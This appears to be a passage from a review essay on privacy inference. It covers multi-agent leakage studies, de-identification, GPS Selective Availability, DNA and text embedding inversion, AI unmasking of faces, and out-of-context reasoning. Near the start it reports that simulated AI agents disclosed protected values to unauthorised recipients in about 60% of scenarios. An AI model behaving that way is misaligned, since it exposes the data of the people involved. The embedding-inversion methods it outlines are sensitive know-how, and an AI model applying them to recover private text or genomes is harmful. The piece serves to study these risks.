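Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, simulated teams of agents doing office work in 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario included a protected value, such as an account number or a diagnosis, that some of the agents weren't supposed to receive. The study found no successful reconstruction of a protected value in 179,098 cases, but in roughly 60% of scenarios an agent disclosed the value directly to someone who shouldn't have had it.

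The researchers then checked whether anyone could infer the value from messages that didn't disclose it. They examined 2,954 single channels, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents. A language model flagged 550 apparent successes, but all of them failed a manual audit. Most showed no evidence of the true value, and in 60 cases one agent's messages contained it word for word, so nobody needed to infer it.

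The design of the scenarios probably explains much of this result. The researchers ran each scenario twice, changing only the protected value. If a story works equally well with either of two account numbers, the rest of the story contains almost no information about which one is right, and the data-processing inequality rules out recovering it from there. The agents' behaviour might still have revealed the value, but a program that tried to tell the two runs apart, using features such as how often the agents called their tools, was right 50.0% of the time after 20 turns, no better than chance.

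The number of cases also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the cases come from the same 485 scenarios. If each scenario counts only once, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that other data or strategies might give a different result.

The other reassuring study, on medical text, is *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026). It combined 13 programs that detect names and other identifiers, and replaced anything that any of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, the combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. In an October 2026 blog post with the same title, Maier concludes that replacing identifiers in clinical text this way "has become very safe".

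To test this, the researchers tried to identify who a passage was about from the words around the missing name. On the discharge letters, a trained attacker succeeded in about one case out of 138, consistent with guessing. But the attack also worked in only 2.73% of cases on the original letters, with all the names in place. In discharge letters, much the same words surround everyone's name, and most patients appeared in only one letter. The researchers accept that the low success rate is due more to the letters than to the protection.

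Their test on company e-mails is better evidence, because the attack worked well on the originals. It ranked the right person first for 72% of queries before the replacement and 0.9% afterwards, or 3.9% with training, compared with 0.03% by chance. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rose to 5.1%. The drawback of the full combination of detectors was that it also altered 38% of the words that weren't identifiers.

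In a separate test on court judgments, a language model had to pick each missing name from ten candidates. It chose correctly 34% of the time when a neutral placeholder had replaced the name, and 11% of the time when a realistic false name had, close to the 10% expected by chance. But an attacker can turn the false names back into placeholders, so 34% is the better measure of the risk. The judgments are public, and the researchers think the model had memorized some of them. On the discharge letters, which aren't public, the model did no better than chance with either kind of replacement.

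### Why the results differ

The studies disagree mainly because they gave the attackers different auxiliary information. A scientist who describes a project in an interview has usually published a paper about it, so an agent can find the paper and read the author's name. The discharge letters, however, were already de-identified when invented names were added to them, so no search could have led to the person counted as the right answer. An account number in a simulated office doesn't appear anywhere else either. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial of 100 queries, in which a model recovered none of the original values from messages that contained substitutes.

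Neither of the reassuring studies gave its attackers web access. The clinical team also left dates in the text and counted only the identifiers it had set out to replace. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) warns that in children's cancer care, a named clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient even after all standard identifiers are removed. An agent that can search local news for a fundraising appeal might well find that patient, and none of the clinical tests would have revealed this risk.

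Reported success rates also depend on who is targeted and what counts as success. Wen and Li's agents identified nearly half of the people in their fictional interviews, all of whom had web pages describing them. Among all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released, Wen and Li verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is closer to the risk for an ordinary participant, though it leaves out any correct matches they couldn't verify. The rate from the fictional interviews is closer to the risk for someone with a large public profile. Ogundoyin and Ikram required the exact protected value, so a good guess at the general type of diagnosis wouldn't have counted, even though it might help an attacker.

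The attackers also varied in strength. Several of the clinical tests used fixed statistical comparisons of words, and the office simulations used fairly small open models. These negative results are therefore weak evidence about what the best current models would find, except where the remaining data contains no information about the missing value.

### Can AI infer everything from everything?

The successes have encouraged the broader belief that AI can infer any fact about a person from any other, but Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think the evidence for this is poor. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, they argue against privacy nihilism, which means giving up on legal distinctions between sensitive and ordinary data because AI supposedly makes them meaningless. They trace the problem with the evidence through three steps in building a model.

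Developers first collect whatever data are easy to get, even if the data have no clear connection with the trait they want to predict. They then often use a convenient substitute for the correct answer about each person. Finally, they report how often the model agrees with the substitute, as if this were its accuracy at predicting the trait. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call the result "conceptual overfitting". One of their examples is a study in which researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to predict the results from the colours in the workers' social media photographs. A clinician would use such a questionnaire alongside interviews, medical history and examinations, so a model that predicts the answers hasn't learned to diagnose depression.

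They also question what a 72% accuracy rate at guessing someone's political party from their face establishes. If the two parties were equally common and the model made equal errors in both directions, its guess would supply about 0.14 bits of information, while singling out one American takes about 28. Such a guess is better than nothing, but it is far from a reliable way to tell someone's politics.

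This criticism is weaker against the re-identification studies. Depression is hard to define, but whether a Hacker News account belongs to a particular person is a matter of fact, so the researchers didn't need a substitute for the right answer. The complaint about convenient data does apply. Lermen and colleagues tested people who had linked their own accounts, and Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves online, because the answers could be checked in those cases. Both teams acknowledge that their success rates can't be applied to the whole population.

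The failures support Engelmann and Nissenbaum more directly. One shared film identified only 3.1% of Reddit users, and none of the 179,098 attempts to deduce a hidden value succeeded. Both success rates should have been higher if AI could infer everything from everything.

But an attacker may not have to infer someone's illness. As with the Netflix ratings, the attacker can use harmless entries to identify a person, such as an AOL user, and then read that person's searches about their health.

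Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI undermines rules based only on the type of data. They would keep the categories but also consider whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, and on what conditions. As in the EDPB's draft guidelines, the answer then depends on the recipient. For an AI system, the recipient is the model together with its training data and tools.

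## Recovering detail from blurred or compressed inputs

An AI that sharpens a blurred photograph may recover detail that survived the blur or invent detail that looks right. The results can be equally convincing, but only recovery undoes the coarsening. Whether recovery is possible depends on how many different originals would have produced the same blurred input.

### Overlapping averages and single blocks

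Suppose a, b and c are the brightness values of three neighbouring pixels, and a blur replaces each neighbouring pair with its average. If the averages are 5 and 7, then a + b = 10 and b + c = 14. Many originals fit these sums, such as (4, 6, 8) and (1, 9, 5). But if someone learns that a is 4, then b = 10 − 4 = 6 and c = 14 − 6 = 8. A row of a thousand pixels can be recovered in the same way from one known value.

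Rounding makes this harder because each error passes to the next pixel. If every sum may be off by 1, then b may be off by 1, c by 2 and the thousandth pixel by 999. More overlapping averages would help keep the errors small, and so would knowing that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

Pixelation replaces each separate block of pixels with its average, so there are no overlaps to exploit. If a block of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, has an average of 100, there are 8,752,741 possible originals, and any one of the four pixels could have any brightness in that range. A program can easily produce a block with that average, but it will almost certainly not be the original.

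Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) showed in *PULSE* that visibly different sharp faces can shrink to the same low-resolution image. Their program found such faces by searching the outputs of a face-generating model. They also explained that older programs produced blurry faces because they tried to minimise their average squared error. The best way to do that is to output a weighted average of all the faces that fit, which is blurry. To produce a sharp face, a program has to pick one candidate, so sharpness is no evidence that it picked the right one.

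The same problem affects medicine. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used AI reconstruction to speed up brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the scan sequences contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for signs of disease.

### Ten years of blurred GPS

From 1990 to 2000 the US military deliberately blurred the civilian signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a practice called Selective Availability. A GPS receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites, which it measures by timing their signals. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the system's designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to 100 metres and the military one to 10, but tests showed a much smaller difference. The Joint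 Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres for national security reasons. The Department of Defense first chose 500 metres, changed this to 100 in 1983, and began the blurring on 25 March 1990. About 95% of civilian readings were then supposed to fall within 100 metres of the true position.

The satellites varied the timing of their clocks and could also broadcast slightly false orbits. A radio signal travels about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so shifting a satellite's clock by 100 nanoseconds makes it seem about 30 metres nearer or farther away. Military receivers had encryption keys that let them remove the error.

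Civilians could remove it with a reference station, a fixed receiver at a precisely known position. The station calculates its true distance from each satellite and compares this with the distance it measures. If the true distance is 20,000,000 metres and the measured distance is 20,000,030, the station broadcasts a correction of 30 metres, and a nearby ship subtracts 30 metres from its own measurement for that satellite. The station's known position serves the same purpose as the known pixel, a = 4. The correction works for the ship because a false clock affects all receivers equally. False orbits cause errors that differ from place to place, so a single station's corrections become less accurate with distance. Wide-area networks solve this by sending a separate orbit correction for each satellite.

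By 1995, commercial and government GPS correction networks routinely achieved accuracies close to one metre in the United States and most other populated areas. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning their own networks to cancel the error that another part of the government was adding.

The Department of Defense argued that enemies would probably use the uncorrected civilian signal, since using corrections took more effort and skill. Some of its representatives added that the military could jam or destroy reference stations. The National Research Council's committee replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a reference station, which took less than an hour and was hard to detect. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error. An attacker who wanted to terrorise a city with chemical or biological weapons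 also didn't need accuracy better than 100 metres. The committee called continued reliance on the blurring "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and recommended setting the error to zero immediately.

The government did so five years later, at the end of 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited the benefits to civilian users and the minimal impact on national security expected in threat assessments. He added that the military could now deny GPS signals to a particular region. According to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), Selective Availability could only blur the signal for the whole world, and ordinary civilian accuracy after the change was 10 to 20 metres or better. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

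Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, limited the accuracy of receivers that had no corrections. It failed against everyone else because all receivers got the same false clock readings, so one receiver at a known position could measure the errors and provide corrections for a whole area.

### DNA embeddings averaged over positions

Embeddings compress a DNA sequence in a way that seems much harder to reverse. A genomic model splits the sequence into tokens of one or more nucleotides (the letters A, C, G and T) and computes a list of numbers for each token. Researchers often average these lists into one list for the whole sequence. Averaging seems as if it should erase the order of the letters, since 4 and 8 have the same average in either order.

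Kreuer and colleagues tested whether DNA sequences can be reconstructed from averaged embeddings, using three models: DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2. Their hypothetical attacker intercepts averaged embeddings sent from one institution to another. The attacker computes embeddings for millions of short sequences from the public human reference genome, then trains a small decoder to turn embeddings back into sequences. The researchers ran the decoder on 50,000 new sequences of each length. The table shows the average similarity between the reconstruction and the original, where 1 means identical and each inserted, deleted or changed letter lowers the score. Random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44.

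| Nucleotides | DNABERT-2 | Evo 2 | Nucleotide Transformer v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The decoders perfectly reproduced 96% of 25-nucleotide sequences from Evo 2 embeddings and 71% from Nucleotide Transformer embeddings. They did so for fewer than 5% of 100-nucleotide sequences with either model. These figures may understate the risk, because both decoders were still improving when training stopped.

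The order survives averaging because each token's numbers already depend on the tokens around it. If a model gave each nucleotide the same numbers wherever it appeared, AC and CA would have identical averages. But these models give A different numbers when it comes before C than when it comes after, and the difference remains in the average. An embedding also has room for this information, since a sequence of 25 nucleotides contains at most 50 bits and an Evo 2 embedding consists of 4,096 numbers. Among 2,000 sampled sequences of 100 nucleotides, no two had the same embedding. The sample is too small to prove that two sequences never share an embedding, but it suggests that averaging mostly makes sequences harder to read and rarely makes two of them indistinguishable.

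Nobody has established why DNABERT-2 resisted better. The three models differ in architecture, size, training data and how they split DNA into tokens. DNABERT-2's tokens vary in length, which might hinder a decoder, but no experiment has separated this from the other differences. Resistance also depends on which layer, or stage of the model's computation, the embedding comes from. In a smaller test with 25 nucleotides, similarity was 0.72 for DNABERT-2's third layer and 0.50 for its last, which the main experiment used. Some of the resistance therefore comes from using the last layer and could be lost with a different one.

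### From a sequence to a person

Kreuer and colleagues also tried to identify one person among 1,000 whose genomes were on file. The attacker had embeddings of 25-nucleotide stretches from a number of locations in the target's genome. In one version the attacker knew each stretch's coordinates, and in the other the attacker had to find them by comparing the reconstructed sequence with the reference genome. The table shows the smallest tested number of locations that identified at least 99% of people. "Variable" locations each include a position where people commonly differ.

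| Model and locations | Coordinates known | Coordinates unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, variable | 32 | 64 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2, variable | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2, variable | 256 | Not reached |
| Evo 2, random | 512 | 2,048 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2, random | 512 | 2,048 |
| DNABERT-2, random | 4,096 | Not reached |

It is unclear how much not knowing the coordinates hurt performance, because the two versions also scored the candidates differently. The target was also always among the 1,000 people, which makes the task easier than searching the general population.

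A decoder trained on the reference genome might fill in the usual letters and miss a person's variants. To check this, the researchers tested the decoder on 338 stretches that contained personal variants and that it had never seen in training. It perfectly reproduced 96% of them from Evo 2 embeddings, 73% from Nucleotide Transformer embeddings and none from DNABERT-2 embeddings, so it did recover personal variants from the first two. But 256 variable locations with known coordinates were enough to identify people from DNABERT-2 embeddings, because slight resemblances add up over many locations, as they do in Homer's attack on pooled DNA.

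These results weaken the part of Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for securing pathogen data that prefers embeddings to raw sequences where feasible. A facility that stores embeddings of short stretches of sequence should guard them as strictly as the sequences themselves. The success rates for viruses could differ from those for human DNA, and a single embedding averaged over a whole viral genome would probably be much harder to invert. But an AI that trains on the embeddings may not need to invert them, because embeddings preserve patterns that help predict what a sequence does, which is why biologists use them.

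### Text embeddings since 2023

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for recovering text from its embedding. One model guesses the text, and a second repeatedly revises the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. In the best setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Companies that build search tools often store text embeddings in databases, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

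Longer texts were much harder to reconstruct. The token overlap between vec2text's reconstructions and the originals, scored from 0 to 100, was 98.6 for questions of about 15 tokens but 51.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the original study's best experiment and recovered 94% of the texts exactly, using 50 rounds of correction and a search that kept several candidate texts at each round. The rate was 59% when the search kept only one candidate, and 1% after a single round. In another setting, the replication recovered 4.8% of texts, compared with 60.9% in the original study.

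*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two later attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator on public data and the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a few leaked embeddings to learn to translate between that model's embeddings and the victim's. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training and no leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to learn which are closest to the target.

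In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes's *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* applied vec2text to newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly from an OpenAI model's embeddings, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For a Mistral model, the rates were 31.6% and 18.5%. The attack used at most five rounds of correction and only one candidate at a time, so rates below the 92% from 2023 don't show that newer embeddings are safer. The same attack recovered only 14.8% and 11.1% from an older open model.

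Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have made the health instructions easier to reconstruct. Inexact reconstructions usually had a similar meaning to the original, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often they contained the right names or numbers. A decoder could therefore get the phrasing right but name the wrong disease.

Attackers can test a guess by computing its embedding and comparing it with the target embedding. A similar test is useless for the averaged block of pixels, because more than eight million originals pass it. Far fewer short texts are likely to have almost the same embedding, so a very close match is good evidence of recovery. In the replication, the average similarity between the two embeddings was 0.99 in the setting where the attack worked and 0.92 in the one where it mostly failed, so an attacker could have used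 the similarity to tell which results to distrust.

### The wrong face

In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Social media users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask from a video still, and the face it produced spread online with a man's name. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that people directed their anger at least two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper. Neither was involved in the shooting, and news organisations identified the agent as somebody else.

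*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the gun-shop owner resembled the man in the AI images. It isn't clear whether that resemblance led people to his name. NPR couldn't immediately determine where the name came from, but Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) reports that people appeared to be running the images through face-recognition tools.

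In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested how closely AI-restored faces match the real ones. They used a face-recognition program that scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of different people averaged 0.04. When they removed the lower half of a face and asked an AI to restore it, the restored face's similarity to the original averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. For photographs of US senators wearing real masks, ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.37.

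These scores are well above those for strangers, so the images contain some information about the person. With a threshold strict enough to wrongly match only one pair of strangers in a million, 52.3% of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits, so nearly half succeeded. With a looser threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 100, only 8.1% failed, but a search through a million faces would return about 10,000 strangers. However, the upper part of each face was visible in the original photograph, and the models may have seen many pictures of senators in training. Running the same test on the original masked photographs would show how much the invented part of each face contributed.

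Enhancement can work well on blurred faces. Ugail, Alawar and Zehi (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, degraded photographs of 3,000 people with blur, noise and compression. Enhancing the photographs raised recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. Blur leaves traces of the whole face, whereas a mask hides the mouth and chin completely. Enhancement can't add information about a person's face that the model didn't already contain, so it probably helped mainly by converting the surviving detail into a form the recognition program could use.

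### Telling recovery from invention

Reconstructing the same input many times often exposes invented detail. Details determined by the input must appear in every reconstruction that fits it, while other details can vary. With the overlapping averages and a = 4, every attempt gives 6 and 8. With the single block, the attempts agree only that the average is 100. Some images of the Minneapolis agent showed him smiling and others didn't, which should have been a warning that detail was being invented. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

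Reconstructions can also agree because the model makes the same assumption every time. In the same test, Gemini's scores varied less than ChatGPT's, ranging from 0.21 to 0.36, but were lower on average. A model that has mostly seen clean-shaven senators might give all 100 faces a bare chin even if the mask hides a beard. Iagaru and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a model's mistakes can look like confident findings.

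A stricter test is to look for two originals that fit the input but differ as much as possible. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) separates the part of an image that the measurement determines from the part that it can't detect. For the block of pixels, the average is determined and the differences between pixels are undetectable. Iagaru and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible program. If two realistic originals both fit the input and lie a distance D apart, any single reconstruction must be at least

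D / 2

away from one of them. A pixel in the averaged block could be 0 or 255, so even the best guess may be wrong by 127.5. Census Bureau researchers applied the same idea when they calculated how much two solutions to their published tables could differ.

This test can be run without the true original, but someone has to decide which originals count as realistic. If none of those originals shows a bearded senator, the bare chin will again look certain. Comparing models trained on different data can help, since they are less likely to have the same gaps.

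## Learning rules and facts that the data do not state

An attacker who reconstructs a census record or sharpens a blurred image of a face is trying to recover one particular original. A dangerous capability, however, consists mostly of general patterns, each of which appears in many records. Privacy methods deliberately preserve such patterns.

Suppose 800 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease. Deleting one patient's record changes the share from 80% to either 79.98% or 80.08%. The change is so small that someone who sees the percentage learns almost nothing about that patient. For the same reason, deleting one record, or a hundred chosen at random, doesn't stop anyone from learning how common the disease is.

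### Finding a rule from two averages

Published summary statistics can also reveal unpublished rules. Suppose two clinics give all their patients the same blood test, and neither releases anyone's diagnosis. In clinic A, 80% of patients have the disease and the average reading is 6.8. In clinic B, 30% have it and the average is 3.8.

Let p be the average reading of people with the disease and n the average of people without it. Then

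0.8p + 0.2n = 6.8

0.3p + 0.7n = 3.8

The first equation gives n = 34 − 4p. Substituting this into the second gives 23.8 − 2.5p = 3.8, so p = 8 and n = 2. A reader who has never seen a diagnosed patient can guess that someone with a reading of 7 is probably ill. The rule also works on the clinics' own patients, so anyone who knows Ana's reading can guess her diagnosis.

Noise that hides individuals barely changes the solution. If clinic A has 1,000 patients and overstates its case count by three, it reports 80.3%, and the solution becomes p = 7.97 and n = 2.01.

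The calculation assumes that ill people have the same average reading in both clinics, and that healthy people do too. If this is false, the answer can be badly wrong. The invented figures below produce the same published numbers.

| Clinic | Share ill | Average if ill | Average if healthy | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| B | 30% | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Here ill people have lower readings than healthy people in each clinic, the opposite of what the equations suggest. Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

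If half the patients at a third clinic are ill, the rule predicts an average reading of 5 there. A very different average would show that the assumption is false, but agreement wouldn't prove it true. Suppose polluted air makes the disease more common and also raises everyone's reading, ill or healthy, so that every patient's reading equals 2 plus 6 times the local share of ill people. All three clinics would then fit the equations exactly, but the readings couldn't be used to tell which of a clinic's patients are ill.

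Individual readings without diagnoses would distinguish between the two explanations. Clinic A's readings should cluster around 8 and 2 if the rule is right, but should all be close to 6.8 if the air is responsible.

### Training a classifier on proportions alone

Machine-learning researchers call the general version of this problem learning from label proportions. A program receives every item, such as a photograph, without its label. For each group of items, it receives only the share that belongs to each class, and it must learn to label individual items. A laboratory creates this kind of problem when it deletes the result of each test but publishes the success rate of each batch.

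In the simplest method, the program estimates the probability that each photograph belongs to each class, averages these estimates over a group, and adjusts itself until the averages match the published shares. But for a group of one cat and one dog, the program can match the shares without telling the animals apart, by giving each photograph a 50% chance of being a cat. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares pairs of photographs. The group contains no pair of two cats, but the 50% estimates imply a 25% chance of one, so matching the pairs pushes the program to give one photograph a high chance of being a cat and the other a low chance.

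*Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which gives every photograph a provisional label. The program picks the most probable combination of labels, by its current estimates, that exactly matches each group's published shares. It then trains on the high-confidence labels as if they were real. The table shows the method's percentage accuracy on new images after training on randomly formed groups.

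| Image collection | Classes | Groups of 16 | Groups of 128 | Every label known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| MiniImageNet | 100 | 66.9 | 19.0 | 74.0 |

With ten classes, replacing the individual labels with each class's share of the group lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, even in groups of 128. The labels cannot be worked out from a single group, since even 16 photographs, eight of them of cats, could be labelled in 12,870 ways. The program succeeds because the same rule has to work in all the groups.

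On MiniImageNet, training on the coarser groups did keep the model from learning most of the skill. A group of 128 images from 100 classes contains about one image of each class, so random groups look much alike. MiniImageNet also has fewer training images than the other datasets. Even so, the model's 19% accuracy is far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

Real groups are rarely random; voters in the same region, for example, tend to resemble one another. Ma, Wang and colleagues compared random groups of 128 images with groups of similar images. Their method was more accurate with the similar groups on CIFAR-10 (75.2% against 66.7%), CIFAR-100 (45.7% against 23.8%) and MiniImageNet (28.4% against 8.5%). The likely reason is that grouping similar images makes the shares differ more from group to group. The clinics example was solvable because the shares were 80% and 30%; two clinics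 with identical shares would have supplied only one useful equation. A statistics office that groups similar people together may therefore reveal more about the general rule than one that mixes them. However, a third way of forming groups did worse than random grouping on CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet, the two collections with 100 classes.

The same researchers tested their method on images of 13 types of blood cell, grouped by patient. It labelled 93.9% of cells correctly, but two much weaker methods reached 66.3%, presumably because some types are far more common than others. Its accuracy was 70.7% when every type counted equally. The researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the test images, which inflates all these figures. They caution that cells from one patient may share hidden physiological factors. Their method assumes that a cell's type depends only on its own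 image, so such factors could cause errors, much as the polluted air does when someone compares clinics.

### Rules without direct examples

Training data that gives only label proportions still includes the names of the classes. A developer might go further and delete every statement and example of a rule from a model's training text. Studies of grammar suggest that this may not stop the model from learning the rule, because language models learn some constructions that are rare or absent in their training data.

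*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for training sentences that help language models learn a grammatical phenomenon without illustrating it directly. For each of 15 phenomena, the researchers measured how much individual training sentences influenced a model's performance. They set aside the sentences that illustrated the phenomenon directly and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Retraining without those 60,000 sentences reduced accuracy more than retraining without a matched random set, for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models.

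A developer could use the same procedure to find and remove indirect evidence for something dangerous. But they would have to know in advance which ability to look for, and they would need a model that already had it in order to measure which sentences helped to teach it. Sentences that help to teach a rule of grammar also teach many other things, so removing them would make the model worse in other ways.

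### The hidden city

A model can also learn a fact even when every document that states it has been removed from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements per city. Each statement gave the coded city's distance or compass direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers also altered each distance by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it to the nearest hundred.

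They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the statements or letting it write out its reasoning. Across ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on these questions.

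The instructions made the task easier by telling the model that the codes stood for real cities, and the experiment used only very well-known ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model seems to have combined rough geography with a strong preference for famous names. If it was in effect choosing among a hundred famous cities, it needed fewer than seven bits of evidence.

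Each distance in the statements has a typical error of a little over 100 kilometres, but the errors are random, and each coded city came with distances to 500 others. A simple program that looks for the best-fitting point on the map should therefore get within about ten kilometres, which is easily close enough to tell Ankara from Istanbul. So the blurred data still determined the answer, and GPT-3.5 failed to find it because of a weakness that a better model, or one with a calculator, might not have.

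In another of the study's tasks, models were trained on single tosses of a biased coin that landed on one side with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these probabilities apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When asked, all the GPT-3.5 models leaned towards 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin leaned further, which let the researchers classify 22 of 24 models correctly. Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down its formula, though they struggled with more complicated functions.

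Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together anything dangerous this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. They also found that GPT-3.5 could not identify the hidden cities when they put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. But they did not let it reason in writing in that test either, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which usually reason at length before they answer.

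Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, lists later work on the same ability, which is reaching a conclusion through reasoning that appears nowhere in the text the model reads or writes. In one experiment, a model trained to make risky financial choices described itself as "risk-loving", although its training data never mentioned risk. Evans also cites evidence that recent models can combine facts they learned separately without writing out the steps, for example to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports another group's finding that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names behaved in general as if it were living in that century.

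In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models used facts from an early stage of training to explain data from a later stage. This matters to developers who filter only the fine-tuning data, because a model may infer more from a harmless-looking example if its earlier training included the relevant background.

These experiments show that a model may still learn a fact after explicit statements of it are removed from the training data. They don't show how often a model reconstructs a fact that its developers wanted to hide, because the researchers built each dataset around one answer and filled it with clues. Ordinary training text contains a wider variety of clues, but they are scattered among large amounts of irrelevant material.

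### Models that have read only old texts

A more natural way to withhold knowledge is to train the AI only on data from before a certain date. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI given everything people knew before 1911 would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Developers have built smaller models of this kind. Machina Mirabilis learned from text written before 1900, and researchers have tested it on modern physics. talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learned from text written before 1931, but it still contains information about some later events.

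Such leaks are hard to prevent. A scanned book may be dated by its first edition but include a preface written fifty years later. If only one document in 10,000 has the wrong date, a collection of 100 million documents contains 10,000 that shouldn't be there. One good summary of a later discovery could be enough to make a model seem to have made the discovery itself. A developer filtering out dangerous knowledge faces the same difficulty, and also can't use dates to identify which documents to remove.

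A model's failure to discover relativity would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1900 than is available today, so a model trained only on the older text will be weaker at everything, including reasoning, and may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks later physics. The tester's questions can also help the model. Einstein had to work out which of many puzzling observations mattered, and a tester who presents the right ones has already done part of that work.

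An AI limited to old texts might infer some scientific theories developed later, but not certain later events. By 1900, physicists had published both Michelson and Morley's failure to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A sufficiently good reasoner could have arrived at relativity as a promising explanation for these results. But it could not have worked out from the texts available in 1900 when the next big earthquake would hit San Francisco or who would win the 1936 US presidential election.

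### Reasoning in invented worlds

Invented physics avoids leaks because nobody has written about it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described three worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a cart stops the moment someone stops pushing it. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and flames rise to their natural place above. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, with no friction or other cause.

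The models received ten to twelve observations from each world. They had to infer the rules, state them precisely, and predict outcomes in new situations. A single mistake failed the attempt. Each model made five attempts per world, and together they passed 6 of 15 in the first world, 6 of 15 in the second and none in the third. Three of the failures in the first world came from sets of rules that were correct but untidy, so the models would have passed nine there if graded only on the physics.

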